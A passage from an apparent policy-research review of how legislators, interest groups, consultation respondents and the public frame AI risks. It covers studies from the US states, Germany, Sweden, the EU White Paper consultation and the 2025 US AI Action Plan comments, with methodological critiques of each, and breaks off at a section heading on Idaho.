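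Committees usually gave even the harms they named less attention than the benefits. For each sector of the economy, the researchers scored benefits and risks separately in every report, with 0 for no discussion, 1 for a brief mention and 2 for a substantial one, so the highest possible total across 18 reports was 36. Benefits scored 30 and risks 21 in government services, and 23 and 17 in health. No report mentioned any risk to agriculture.

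Committees also heard from a narrow range of people. New Jersey's committee consulted 35 outside participants, including 19 from industry (54%, well above industry's share in Congress), 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Migineishvili and colleagues found few labour organisations or community groups on the panels, although Wisconsin's report said that workers should "have a seat at the table".

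Like Leach, they found that officials treated the spread of AI as inevitable. New Jersey's committee warned that adopting AI would become harder the longer the state waited. The finding is more credible because two studies of different records reached it, but both were by scholars critical of the idea that technology develops by itself, so they may have been alert to the same phrases.

The recommendations were often vague. Many committees proposed teaching the public about AI. Texas went further and proposed mandatory risk assessments for high-risk systems in government and business. Connecticut recommended a permanent advisory committee, and Vermont advised against any new state regulation of AI for now.

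## Legislators compared with experts, lobbyists and the public

A committee's report mixes what legislators already thought with what witnesses told them. To separate the two, researchers can use the same rules to code statements about AI from legislators, lobbyists, scientists and ordinary people, then compare the groups. If the texts are dated, researchers can also check which group took up a subject first.

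### Germany: who linked AI to what

Lemke and colleagues compared how different speakers discussed AI in the two years around November 2018, when the German government adopted its national AI strategy. Of the 6,421 statements they coded by hand, 3,762 come from the government's consultation on the strategy, 2,081 from the Bundestag and 578 from 281 randomly chosen newspaper articles. For each statement they recorded the speaker, the speaker's organisation and the policy field to which the speaker linked AI. The fields come from the Comparative Agendas Project, a scheme that political scientists in many countries use to sort political texts into subjects such as health, defence and labour.

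Like the broad themes in studies of floor debates, these fields show who linked AI to which subjects, but not how worried they were. The civil rights field covers both privacy and discrimination, and the scheme has no field for losing control of AI.

Discourse network analysis turns coded statements into a map on which each actor and each policy field is a point. A line joins an actor to a field if the actor linked AI to it, and the line is thicker the more often the actor did so. No lines join actors directly, but actors who talk about the same fields end up close together.

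Suppose a large party gives 20 speeches about AI and a small party gives five. If a member brings up face scanning three times in one speech, it counts once, so repetitive speakers don't thicken the line. The coders might end up with these totals:

| | Technology | Labour | Civil rights | All links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large party | 16 | 8 | 4 | 28 |
| Small party | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |

Civil rights makes up 50% of the small party's links but only 14% of those of the large party, which has far more speaking time. An uncorrected map would still draw both parties' lines to civil rights equally thick. Lemke and colleagues corrected for such differences in the parliamentary and newspaper data, where speaking rules and journalists decide how much room each actor gets. They did not correct the consultation data, because respondents could write as much as they liked within the same form. They then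 used software to pick out the "backbone", the strong lines that form the map's main structure. In the example, these would probably run from the large party to technology and from the small party to civil rights.

All the German parties had strong links to technology and to domestic commerce, which covers business and consumer matters. Each party also had its own subjects.

| Party | Other fields with strong links to AI |
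|---|---|
| Christian Democrats (in government) | Education, international affairs, macroeconomics |
| Social Democrats (in government) | Labour, education |
| Free Democrats | Government operations, education, health |
| Greens | Environment, transport, international affairs |
| The Left | Civil rights, social welfare |
| Alternative for Germany | Law and crime, civil rights, foreign trade |

Voters already associated the parties with most of these subjects. Political scientists call this issue ownership, and it suggests that members fitted AI into their existing programmes more than they adopted a new worry from experts. Civil rights appears for both the furthest-left and furthest-right parties, which may have had quite different violations in mind.

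In the consultation, companies, business associations and scientists had strong links to technology, government operations and domestic commerce. Companies and business associations shared an interest in education, and business associations and scientists shared an interest in the labour market. The strong link Lemke and colleagues report for citizen groups is to technology, though they had expected these groups to concentrate on subjects such as civil rights and the environment. The researchers found little open conflict between business and citizen groups, which mostly wrote about different subjects.

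The ministries appear only in the newspaper data. The health ministry talked only about health, the transport ministry only about transport, and the justice ministry mostly about civil rights. The labour and economics ministries, which helped lead work on the strategy, connected AI to several fields, as did the Chancellery. These patterns may partly reflect whom reporters call, since a journalist writing about hospital software is likely to ask the health ministry for comment. They also rest on few statements, because the 578 newspaper statements are divided among all kinds of actors.

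### Whose agenda resembled the government's

Lemke and colleagues also used a dictionary search to count words associated with each policy field in a larger set of 4,038 documents and in the strategy itself. They then compared how much attention each debate and the strategy gave to each field. The correlation with the strategy was 0.9 for the consultation, 0.77 for the newspapers and 0.51 for parliament.

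The government's priorities were much closer to those of the companies, associations and scientists who answered the consultation than to those of the Bundestag. Lobbyists may have shaped the strategy, but the similarity could also have other causes. The respondents were commenting on parts of the planned strategy, so their answers would have followed its headings even if the government had ignored them all. The Bundestag debates also stretched over two years, while the consultation and the strategy came out within months of each other.

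Members of the Bundestag paid more attention than the other speakers to some fields where AI poses risks. Technology was the leading field in the newspapers and the consultation, while the leading fields in parliament were government operations and international cooperation, along with civil rights, labour and education. Part of the difference may come from the dictionary, because members of parliament use words for government whatever the subject. Lemke and colleagues still conclude that most actors treated AI as a matter of innovation and paid less attention to civil rights.

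Parliament also spread its attention slightly more widely. Shannon's H, a common measure of spread, is 0 when all attention goes to one field and rises as the shares even out. It was 2.46 for parliament, 2.44 for the newspapers and 2.31 for the consultation. With natural logarithms, which agenda studies normally use, parliament's score is equivalent to equal attention to about 12 fields, and the consultation's to about 10. The gap is small, so the debates differed mainly in which fields they favoured.

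### Academics on Sweden's opinion pages

In the German consultation, scientists had much the same priorities as business. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, a study of opinion pieces in leading Swedish newspapers between January 2000 and October 2023, academics were the group most likely to warn about AI. A keyword search found 318 pieces, but only 74 were about AI. Three readers, trained in economics, computer science and political science, divided the articles among themselves.

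An article counted as being about risk only if a risk was central to its argument. Short-term risks were concrete, present problems, such as unreliable face recognition in police work. Long-term risks were hypothetical dangers and threats to humanity's existence, and they mostly correspond to the catastrophic framing.

| Authors | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 8 | 14 | 9 |
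| Industry | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Industry and academics together | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Politicians | 0 | 3 | 9 |

The cells add up to 74, but the published totals for four of the groups differ from them by one or two, including 14 articles by politicians instead of 12. On either count, academics wrote more than twice as many articles as politicians. No politician made long-term risk the main point, and most of their articles did not focus on any risk. Af Malmborg describes a similar lack of criticism in the Riksdag before ChatGPT, according to the University of Agder's account of his thesis.

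The academics emphasized different risks depending on their field. Of the 15 entries for computer scientists, 13 were about short-term risk and none about long-term risk. Warnings about humanity's future came mostly from mathematicians, economists and philosophers, and a single mathematician wrote four of them. A Swedish politician would probably have heard about bias or unreliable software from a computer scientist and about extinction from that mathematician. In the United States, by contrast, the expert Sanders cited to the Senate was a computer scientist, Geoffrey Hinton.

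*Setting the AI Agenda* concludes, as a preliminary finding, that academics rather than politicians are leading the debate. Its counts show who published most, which is weaker evidence than "leading" suggests. Opinion editors choose what to print and may prefer a professor on a technical subject, while politicians can speak in parliament or through their parties. To show that academics led, a researcher would have to find their arguments in politicians' later speeches. Only one person read each article, so there is no measure of how often two people would agree on the risk label.

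Academics are less prominent at US congressional hearings, where industry supplies more of the witnesses. A group can therefore dominate opinion pages in one country but be a minority among committee witnesses in another.

### The public on Reddit and Twitter

Neither the German nor the Swedish study has much information about people who speak only for themselves. Social media provides some evidence, but only about the people who use it. *What does Reddit actually talk about when it discusses AI*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorts Reddit posts into 23 topics, including lost jobs, regulation, distrust of AI companies, fake content, technical safety and whether an AI could be a person. No single topic dominates, as the largest accounts for only about 10% of the posts.

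Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested whether legislators follow the public. The data cover January 2017 to December 2019 and include 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI from members of the 115th and 116th Congresses, and 5,773 New York Times articles that mention artificial intelligence.

Schiff used keyword lists to detect three frames. The innovation frame presents AI as a source of growth and productivity. The competition frame concerns rivalry with other countries, above all China. The ethics frame covers inequality, racial and gender bias, transparency, human rights and safety, and so combines several risks that other studies code separately. A message could contain more than one frame or none.

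| Source | Messages about AI | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tweets | 4,895,518 | 19% | 5% | 4% |
| Congress tweets | 1,477 | 28% | 28% | 13% |
| New York Times articles | 5,773 | 90% | 68% | 69% |

The newspaper's percentages are high partly because an article has many more words than a tweet, and one keyword is enough to count it under a frame. Trends within each source are therefore easier to interpret. In Congress, the ethics and competition frames were both almost absent in early 2017. By the end of 2019, ethics appeared in about half of all AI tweets, overtaking innovation, and competition in about a quarter. Among members of the public tweeting under #AI, ethics rose only from 5–6% to 8%.

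### Testing who follows whom

A plain correlation between two series of tweets would prove little, because interest in AI was growing everywhere. Any two rising series are correlated, even if they have nothing to do with each other. Schiff therefore used models that remove the trend. For AI tweets as a whole, the simplest way to write the selected model is in terms of changes from one week to the next:

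ΔCₜ = β ΔPₜ + εₜ + θ εₜ₋₁

ΔCₜ is the change in Congress's tweets in week *t*, and ΔPₜ is the change in the public's. εₜ is the part that the model can't predict, and θ sets how much of last week's unpredicted part carries over. If β is above zero, Congress tends to tweet more about AI in weeks when the public does. Schiff ran the model in both directions for each pair of sources. The table gives the increase in one source's messages, relative to its usual weekly number, when the other source's messages rise by one standard deviation, a typical fluctuation. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

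| Frame | Public on Congress | Congress on public | New York Times on Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages about AI | 22.4%* | 2.4%* | 13.1%* |
| Innovation | 20.2%* | 1.7%* | 18.0%* |
| Ethics | 13.1% | 2.8% | 13.6% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 1.4% | 3.7% |

Schiff infers that the public influences Congress but is hardly influenced by it. For tweets about AI in general, the 22.4% increase is about one and a half extra tweets a week, on a baseline of 6.66 from all of Congress.

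The gap between 22.4% and 2.4% is weaker evidence of which side leads than it looks. The model compares the same weeks both times, with the two sides swapped, and the evidence for a link is about equally strong in each direction (p = 0.003 and 0.002). The percentages differ so much partly because small counts vary more in percentage terms. If tweets arrived independently, chance alone would move Congress's baseline of 6.66 tweets a week by about 2.6, or 39%, but would move the public's baseline of 31,322 by only 0.6%. An effect expressed as a percentage will therefore tend to look larger for Congress, even if neither side leads.

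Schiff's other model suits the question better because it predicts Congress's tweets from the previous two weeks of its own tweets, the public's tweets and the newspaper's articles. Similar equations predict the public's tweets and the newspaper's articles. If the public's past tweets improve the prediction for Congress after accounting for Congress's own past tweets, the public's tweets were shifting before Congress's.

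For AI tweets in general, public attention moved before congressional attention and accounted for about 9–10% of the variation in it. Congress had no comparable effect on the public. The New York Times had a smaller, borderline effect on Congress. Schiff found that the public also led Congress on innovation, but not on ethics or competition.

The study did not detect an effect of the public on Congress's attention to ethics, but Schiff notes that there could still be some influence. Congress's baseline was about two ethics tweets a week, too few to detect a modest influence reliably. In the same-week model, the estimated effect was about a quarter of a tweet for ethics and just under half a tweet for innovation. That difference is too small to show that Congress responded to the public on innovation but not on ethics. The evidence that the public led Congress on AI in general is stronger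 than the evidence that it led only on innovation.

### What coming first proves

Public tweets can clearly precede legislators' tweets without influencing them. If a company releases face recognition software on a Monday, thousands of people who work in technology might tweet about it that afternoon, while a senator's staff read the news, draft a statement and post it the following week. The public's tweets would help to predict the senator's, but the senator would have posted the same thing if nobody had tweeted. The model controls for newspaper coverage, which removes some of this problem, but it doesn't include product launches, hearings, lobbyists' visits or elections, so Schiff warns against a causal reading.

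Weekly data can also miss influence. If a member replies to voters' complaints within a day, the measures for both rise in the same week, and a model built on past weeks cannot detect the influence. A slow influence, such as an advocacy group that spends a year briefing staff, would fall outside the two-week window. To trace a shock from one source to another, the statistical procedure also has to assume which side moves first within a week.

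If members of Congress had been setting the public's agenda, their tweets should have helped to predict the public's. They didn't, which counts against the idea that people on Twitter were mostly repeating politicians, at least in those three years. Politicians may have been responding to the public, or to the same events as the public but more slowly.

The comparison also depends on who counts as the public. Barberá and colleagues (2019) studied 100 policy topics and found that the general public did not lead Congress, though more attentive and partisan groups had a modest influence. Schiff cites this study as a contrast to the AI result. But people who tweet with #AI are unlikely to be typical voters, and Schiff thinks the group's makeup explains its enthusiasm for innovation. If most of them follow or work in technology, they resemble Barberá's attentive groups more than the general public,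 and the two findings may agree.

Tweets under #AI are unlikely to explain the growth of the ethics frame in Congress. The newspaper may have contributed, since its estimated effect on ethics tweets was about as large as the public's, though it fell just short of significance (p = 0.079). Universities and civil society groups, which wrote much of the early work on AI ethics, may also have contributed, but the data include neither as a separate group. Testing whether a message from such a group changes what legislators do would require randomly choosing which legislators receive it, as a later field experiment did.

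## What consultation submissions say about risk

Consultation submissions go straight to the officials drafting a policy, but respondents are answering a government's questions, and the form of those questions affects which risks they mention. The two largest cases studied are the European Commission's 2020 consultation on its AI White Paper, which preceded the EU's AI Act, and the US government's 2025 request for comments on its AI Action Plan.

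### Six concerns rated from 1 to 5

The Commission's questionnaire listed six concerns and asked respondents to rate each from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). The concerns were that AI might endanger safety, breach fundamental rights, discriminate, act in ways nobody can explain, make it harder for injured people to get compensation, or be inaccurate.

Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, started with all 1,216 responses and removed 460 that did not identify the respondent, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens. Of the remaining 505, 201 came from companies and business associations, 109 from non-governmental organisations (NGOs), 85 from academic institutions and 110 from others, such as trade unions and public authorities. The scores below are based on their regression estimates.

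| Concern | Business | Academic | NGOs | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of fundamental rights | 4.30 | 4.63 | 4.81 | 4.70 |
| Discrimination | 4.24 | 4.57 | 4.75 | 4.68 |
| Danger to safety | 4.02 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 4.61 |
| Unexplainable actions | 3.84 | 4.44 | 4.48 | 4.45 |
| Inaccuracy | 3.57 | 4.15 | 4.29 | 4.46 |
| Harder to get compensation | 3.55 | 4.11 | 4.52 | 4.42 |
| All six | 3.92 | 4.39 | 4.60 | 4.57 |

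All four groups put fundamental rights first and discrimination second. Business scored every concern lower than the other groups did, but its average was still close to "important". The gap between business and NGOs was about half a point for rights and discrimination and almost a full point for compensation, the concern most likely to cost companies money.

Technology companies scored about 0.4 points lower than other businesses, a difference that is not significant at the usual 5% level. An appendix table shows them scoring higher, but only a lower score fits the overall business average of 3.92. Businesses also worried slightly less in countries with strong commercial AI sectors.

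Organisation type explains only about 19% of the variation in overall concern, so respondents within each group differed a lot. In *What Survives Legalisation?*, a master's thesis on the same consultation, Lake (2026) found clusters of shared beliefs that cut across industry, civil society and public authorities.

Company size was one source of disagreement within business. The European Commission's *Public consultation on the AI White Paper* (2020) reports that 41% of small and medium-sized companies wanted new legislation, compared with 11% of large ones. Among private citizens, whom Tallberg and colleagues left out, 56% wanted new legislation.

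### What the list left out

The results include no separate score for privacy, because the questionnaire listed it with data protection and workers' rights as examples of the fundamental rights that AI might breach. A campaigner against face recognition and a union worried about software that monitors warehouse staff would therefore both have rated the same item. Bias had its own item, and the safety item could cover anything from a faulty medical device to human extinction.

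Wahl (2020), in *Commission*, a news item on the interim results, reports that 90% of participants feared violations of fundamental rights. "Feared" is a strong word for rating an item on a list. Respondents could also give every concern a 5, and many nearly did, so the ratings show little about which risk they would tackle first.

Respondents could add concerns in their own words. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, rated five of the six concerns at 5 and inaccuracy at 4 in its submission, *European Commission Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). It also added concerns about opaque, privately owned technology and the use of AI in public services without democratic oversight. Other respondents wrote about accountability and people's capacity to make their own choices, and some citizens raised jobs and the power of technology companies in position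 papers. The European Commission describes these worries but gives no percentages for them, so concern about job loss cannot be compared numerically with concern about discrimination.

Listing risks on a form can lead respondents to choose ones they would not have raised themselves. When a later question asked which risks the law should spell out, 78% of respondents chose cyber risks, 77% personal security, 48% mental health and 43% loss of connectivity, all of which were options on the form. Hardly anyone would name loss of connectivity as a danger of AI without being prompted, and it does not appear in the European Commission's summary of the open answers.

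The best evidence on privacy comes from a question about identifying people remotely in public places, for example by their faces. Overall, 28% of respondents wanted a ban, but the share was 55% among citizens, 29% in civil society, 15% in academia and 4% among both businesses and public authorities. Most public authorities wanted specific EU rules before anyone used the technology. Among businesses, 30% had no opinion and 30% would allow it in certain cases. These differences are much larger than those on the six general concerns, probably because respondents had to choose between policies.

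Businesses also complained about the questionnaire. Thales, a French aerospace company, wrote that "the emphasis seems to be put more on concerns than on opportunities" (quoted in Tallberg and colleagues). The complaint is fair if the answers are used to measure framing, because a list of six dangers leaves little room to frame AI as an opportunity.

Consultations can also steer respondents towards principles. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), a report for the European Commission, describes an Australian consultation that emphasised fairness, transparency, accountability and the ability to contest decisions. A respondent who endorses fairness may be worried about biased software or may simply approve of the principle.

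### Ten thousand comments on the American plan

In February 2025 the White House invited public comments on a plan to strengthen American leadership in AI, and in April it published 10,068 responses. For *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of them closely and used a Google language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to label every response with up to two "worldviews" from a list of six.

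| Worldview | What the comment stresses | Closest framing |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist | Speed, deregulation, competitiveness | Opportunity |
| National security hawk | AI as a strategic asset against rivals | Opportunity, or fear of a rival's AI |
| Open AI innovator | Open-source models and shared data | Opportunity |
| Responsible AI advocate | Fairness, accountability, transparency | Bias |
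| Public interest AI | Rights, consent, inclusion | Privacy or bias |
| Safety advocate | Long-term and catastrophic risks | Catastrophic |

None of the six worldviews is mainly about jobs, and none fits someone who simply opposes AI. The model could not find a valid second worldview for 463 comments, most of them deeply hostile to AI. Many of their writers said that training AI on creative works is theft, and some feared job losses or environmental damage. The model also discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or vague, including one that called AI "a huckster scam". The researchers say they were not judging such views, but the filter still removed some of the strongest opposition.

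To test the method, Carvão and colleagues compared Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The two models agreed on about 99% of institution types and 85% of worldviews. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with human coders, since both models may make the same mistake. The researchers report no human-coded sample.

A more serious problem is that the paper's "civil society" category is too broad. It contains 9,318 of the 9,583 remaining comments, or 97%. Most are from individuals, but the category also includes universities, governments, trade associations and companies outside the technology sector, such as PepsiCo and JPMorgan Chase. The paper's account of what civil society wants is based mainly on comments from organisations, drawn from the 45 comments that the researchers read closely.

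Some organisations asked for protection against specific harms. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights linked AI to wrongful arrests and denied loans, and asked for regular bias audits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted the public to be able to comment before government agencies buy AI systems. A Harvard research group warned that AI could manipulate voters.

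Technology companies mostly asked for investment in data centres and energy, and for federal rules that would override state laws. They rarely mentioned discrimination. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon stressed speed, while Microsoft and IBM talked more about trust, though they preferred voluntary standards. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted the government to punish people who misuse AI instead of regulating developers. Anthropic, unusually, asked for mandatory tests of models that might threaten national security.

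According to IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an AI-assisted analysis by a Washington think tank, individuals submitted 9,313 of the comments, and about 95% of those concerned AI and copyright. Many focused on artists, so these complaints overlap with the labour framing, as they do in parliamentary speeches.

The two analyses disagree about how many submissions count as policy input. IFP describes over 90% of the individual comments, which would be more than 8,300, as extremely short and lacking substance, while Carvão and colleagues discarded only 485. This affects any percentage taken from the comments, because a strict filter leaves mostly organisations and a loose one leaves mostly artists and their supporters.

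IFP focused on submissions from 721 organisations and extracted 4,784 recommendations, each of which could fall under more than one topic. Infrastructure accounted for 1,129, security for 721, talent and education for 662, and gathering evidence of AI's risks for 605. Developers of the most advanced models tended to avoid ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks. These are counts of proposals, so they are a better measure of how organisations framed the response to AI than of what worried them.

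### How the requests compare with the plan

Carvão and colleagues finished their paper in June 2025, a month before the White House published the plan. *AI in every home*, by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), compares the plan with the comments, concentrating on the 755 from organisations.

| In many comments and in the plan | In many comments but missing from the plan | Much more prominent in the plan than in the comments |
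|---|---|---|
| AI education and retraining | Guidance on copyright | Opposition to "woke AI" |
| Data centres and energy | A federal privacy law | Export controls and chip manufacturing |
| Cooperation between government and industry | Safeguards for high-risk uses | Military involvement in AI development |

Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who submitted comments for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan raised copyright, but the plan doesn't mention it. When President Trump launched the plan, he argued against enforcing copyright so strictly that it would hold back innovation. The number of comments on a subject was therefore a poor guide to what the plan would contain.

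The plan matched industry's comments more closely, but that doesn't prove the comments had any effect. The order that commissioned the plan had made American dominance in AI the goal, so companies that asked for faster construction and fewer rules were asking for what the administration already wanted.

Some requests about risk made it into the plan. The advocacy group Public Knowledge criticized the plan in *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*, but its policy counsel credited experts' comments with influencing the sections on testing AI systems and on research. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) places seven sections of the plan under safety and security, five under national security and two under civil and human rights. One of those two is about free speech and "American values", and the other is about fake evidence in court.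 Neither deals with the biased lending and policing that the Leadership Conference described.

### Tracing each label to a quotation

Readers of these American studies have to take most of the labels on trust. Carvão and colleagues had their model justify each worldview with a one-sentence reason or a quotation, so a label could rest on the model's paraphrase. In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) built a system that requires a quotation for every label. They tested it on 4,322 submissions about the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law, and say it can handle other consultations with rewritten instructions and new texts.

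If a trade union submits a 12-page PDF, the system converts the pages to text, splits them into paragraphs and sets aside those that look garbled or too short. A language model reads each remaining paragraph separately, names the topics it finds and copies out at least one passage to support each topic. A user can then look up how many unions raised a topic, read the supporting quotations and trace each one to its paragraph and submission.

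The test produced 15,368 topic labels and 20,951 quotations. Software found 99.1% of the quotations in the source text, allowing for small differences, which leaves roughly 190 that the model may have made up or altered. Bertaglia and colleagues have not yet systematically tested whether the topics are right, and a genuine quotation can still have the wrong label.

Quotations make precision easy to check, because a reader can compare each label with its quotation and reject the bad ones. They help much less with recall, because a passage the model overlooks has no quotation to check. The system partly addresses this by recording the paragraphs it never sent to the model. Its designers found that the worst errors came from converting documents to text, as when software reads straight across a page printed in two columns.

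The model started with seven topics set by the Commission but could add new ones. About 11% of its labels fell outside the seven, including age verification and censorship by payment companies. The added labels came in 1,458 versions, many of them near-duplicates, which the team merged into 224. The six concerns in the 2020 questionnaire were easier to compare, but the questionnaire did not capture concerns outside its list.

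A researcher could study risk framings by replacing the seven topics with catastrophic, labour, privacy and bias framings, while still letting the model add others. The researcher would also have to instruct the model to identify the writer's position, because the current system gives supporters and opponents of a measure the same topic label. The choice of model would also affect the results. When Carvão and colleagues had six commercial models score how strongly Colorado's AI law emphasises civil and human rights, the scores ranged from 64 to 88 out of 100.

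### Who answers, and how often

The American comments are not representative of the country's opinions on AI, although Carvão and colleagues call them a "representative snapshot." Anyone could respond, and the people who did were overwhelmingly worried about copyright. About 40% of the individuals were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym, so nobody can check who they were or correct for the imbalance.

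Tallberg and colleagues are more careful and avoid generalising beyond the organisations that took part. Nobody knows how many organisations had a stake in European AI policy, so they could not measure the bias in their sample. Earlier research on EU consultations disagrees about whether business is overrepresented. Their comparison of business with NGOs is more reliable than the averages, but it could also be skewed if only the most worried NGOs responded.

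Organisations with the same view often submit similar text. EDRi objected to AI in public services "without democratic oversight, transparency or sufficient evidence to justify the need/ purpose". PICUM, an NGO that supports undocumented migrants, objected to AI "without adequate democratic oversight, transparency or evidence to justify the need or purpose". The European Commission mentions nine respondents who said that small companies should get no exemption from fundamental rights because they can cause harm too, and EDRi makes the same point in almost the same words. The respondents may have worked from a common draft.

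Shared text is a legitimate way to campaign, and nine organisations that sign the same argument show wider support than one. But a researcher studying how many people arrived at a worry independently should count the argument once. Software can find copies in very large collections. Bertaglia and colleagues report that one American team searched for duplicates among nearly three million comments on federal rules.

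Even without copied submissions, a company's views can be counted more than once if it comments both directly and through an association. IBM and Meta each commented on the American plan, and so did the AI Alliance, which they founded. Carvão and colleagues told their model to classify the companies as "Big Tech" and this kind of association as "civil society", so the same interests can appear on both sides of the comparison. The EU data avoids this problem by classifying both companies and their trade associations as business, but it still gives extra weight to the views of companies that are represented twice. Tallberg and colleagues analysed companies and associations separately and found that both were less worried than the other groups.

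AI-written submissions make shared campaigns harder to detect. The 2020 consultation closed more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, but respondents to both 2025 consultations could have used chatbots, and no study of the 2025 consultations reports a test for machine-written text. A search for duplicates will find a letter pasted by a thousand supporters, but if each supporter asks a chatbot to reword it, the submissions may look like a thousand independent opinions. Some of those people may sincerely hold the view and have used a chatbot only because they write poorly in English, so deleting all machine-written submissions would exclude them too.

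## A field experiment, a survey and early state laws

Counting comments cannot show whether a message affected the people who received it. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, political scientists at Purdue University, tested this in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023) by randomly assigning legislators to receive different messages. Daniel Schiff had earlier compared the tweets of Congress and the public.

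### Six emails to 7,300 offices

In late 2021 the two researchers and a non-partisan AI think tank emailed the offices of all US state legislators, more than 7,300 in total. They randomly assigned each office one of six versions. Some versions told a story, some gave neutral expert information with a fact sheet, and the control versions gave only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each email also used one of two issue frames, technological competition or the ethical implications of AI.

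*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes one story about growing competition between the United States and China, and another about Robert Williams, an innocent man arrested because of a facial recognition error. In the terms used for speeches, the first is close to an opportunity framing with a rival added, and the second to a bias or privacy framing. The experiment did not compare either story with a warning about extinction or mass unemployment.

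Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by whether someone in the office clicked through to the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended a webinar for state legislators that December. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and narratives by 34%. The ethical frame worked as well as the economic one in both parties.

The percentages are increases over the control group's rate, so their margin of error depends on how many control offices engaged. Suppose the researchers had assigned about 2,400 offices to each kind of content, and 10% of the control group had engaged. The 28% increase from expert information would then be a gain of 2.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.8. If only 2% of the control group had engaged, the gain would be about 0.6 points with a margin of 0.8, and chance could explain it. At either rate, the difference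 between 28% and 34% is too small to show that stories work better than facts. The researchers could also have missed a modest difference between the ethical and economic frames.

Schiff and Schiff counted clicks rather than opened emails, which would have been weaker evidence. But a click shows only that a legislator or an aide wanted to know more. A member who plans to oppose every AI bill may click on a story about a wrongful arrest just to prepare a reply. The experiment did not track whether recipients later sponsored a bill, changed a provision or voted differently.

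An experiment closer to lawmaking appears in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* Zelizer (2018) randomly chose which members of a state legislature received research on pending bills, to see whether it affected their support. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that stories can undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies, so the story that attracts the most clicks may still lose votes.

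Legislators engaged more with the emails in states where the legislature has more staff and longer sessions, perhaps partly because they have aides who can follow up on a link. Legislators in states that had not yet passed an AI law also engaged more. Some American legislatures meet for only a month a year, and Schiff and Schiff point out that the places with the least access to information may be the hardest to reach.

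### What 129 offices answered

In December 2021 the same researchers followed up with a questionnaire to 7,355 state legislators. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports the answers of the 129 offices in 44 states that responded, a rate of about 2%. Nobody from California or Texas, the two most populous states, took part. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

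| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support legislation on data privacy | 70% | 61% |
| Government needs to regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in recommending products, news and posts | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating labour | 30% | 18% |
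| Risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

The parties mostly agreed that AI was risky but disagreed about what government should do. Overall, 65% of respondents wanted to start regulating now and 96% wanted careful management of AI, but Republicans were about 31 percentage points less likely to support more government expertise in AI. Among Republicans, 53% preferred oversight and incentives without formal regulation, and another 8% would have let companies regulate themselves. Questions about specific uses showed differences that the general question about ethical risks did not, especially for use by the police or the army.

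The evidence that the parties agree is weaker than the evidence that they disagree. The sample contained only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a gap between them has to reach roughly 17 points to be statistically significant. The gaps on automating labour (12 points) and privacy (nine points) are smaller than that but could still be real.

Jacobson and colleagues also used principal component analysis, a method for finding a few underlying dimensions behind many answers. Among the 91 legislators who answered all 12 selected questions, the main dimension ran from enthusiasm for innovation to concern for ethics and regulation. It accounted for 54% of the variation and had little relation to party. Party mattered more on a second dimension, which accounted for 21%.

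The legislators who answered the AI questionnaire were probably more interested in the subject than the 98% who did not. All the offices had been part of the email experiment shortly before, so some respondents may have had its stories or fact sheets in mind. The wording of the questions could also have influenced the answers. The policing question, for example, included the claim that predictive systems increase arrests in minority neighbourhoods without reducing crime. No question was about extinction or loss of control over AI, and the closest was about weapons and a "reckless arms race".

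### Shopping for a policy field

Jacobson and colleagues then examined how legislators behaved when considering actual bills. They focused on what political scientists call policy subsystems, which are established fields such as criminal justice or insurance. Each has its own interest groups, familiar solutions and, often, an entrenched disagreement between the parties.

AI had no such field of its own between 2019 and 2022, so a sponsor could present defendant-scoring software as a matter of criminal justice, civil rights or government technology. Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for attaching a new issue to whichever existing field offers the most favourable politics. The better-known "venue shopping" means choosing an institution, for instance taking a dispute to court instead of the legislature. Subsystem shopping can happen within a single committee, when a sponsor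 changes what the bill is supposed to be about.

The researchers started with 19 AI measures that states enacted from 2019 to 2022. Most set up study groups, encouraged the technology or built government expertise. Six regulated AI. The researchers left out one of these, Alabama's law on facial recognition, partly because they could not get enough records, and grouped the other five into four cases. They also excluded general data privacy laws and laws on self-driving vehicles, so the cases underrepresent the privacy framing in state law.

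### Idaho: from racial bias to open records

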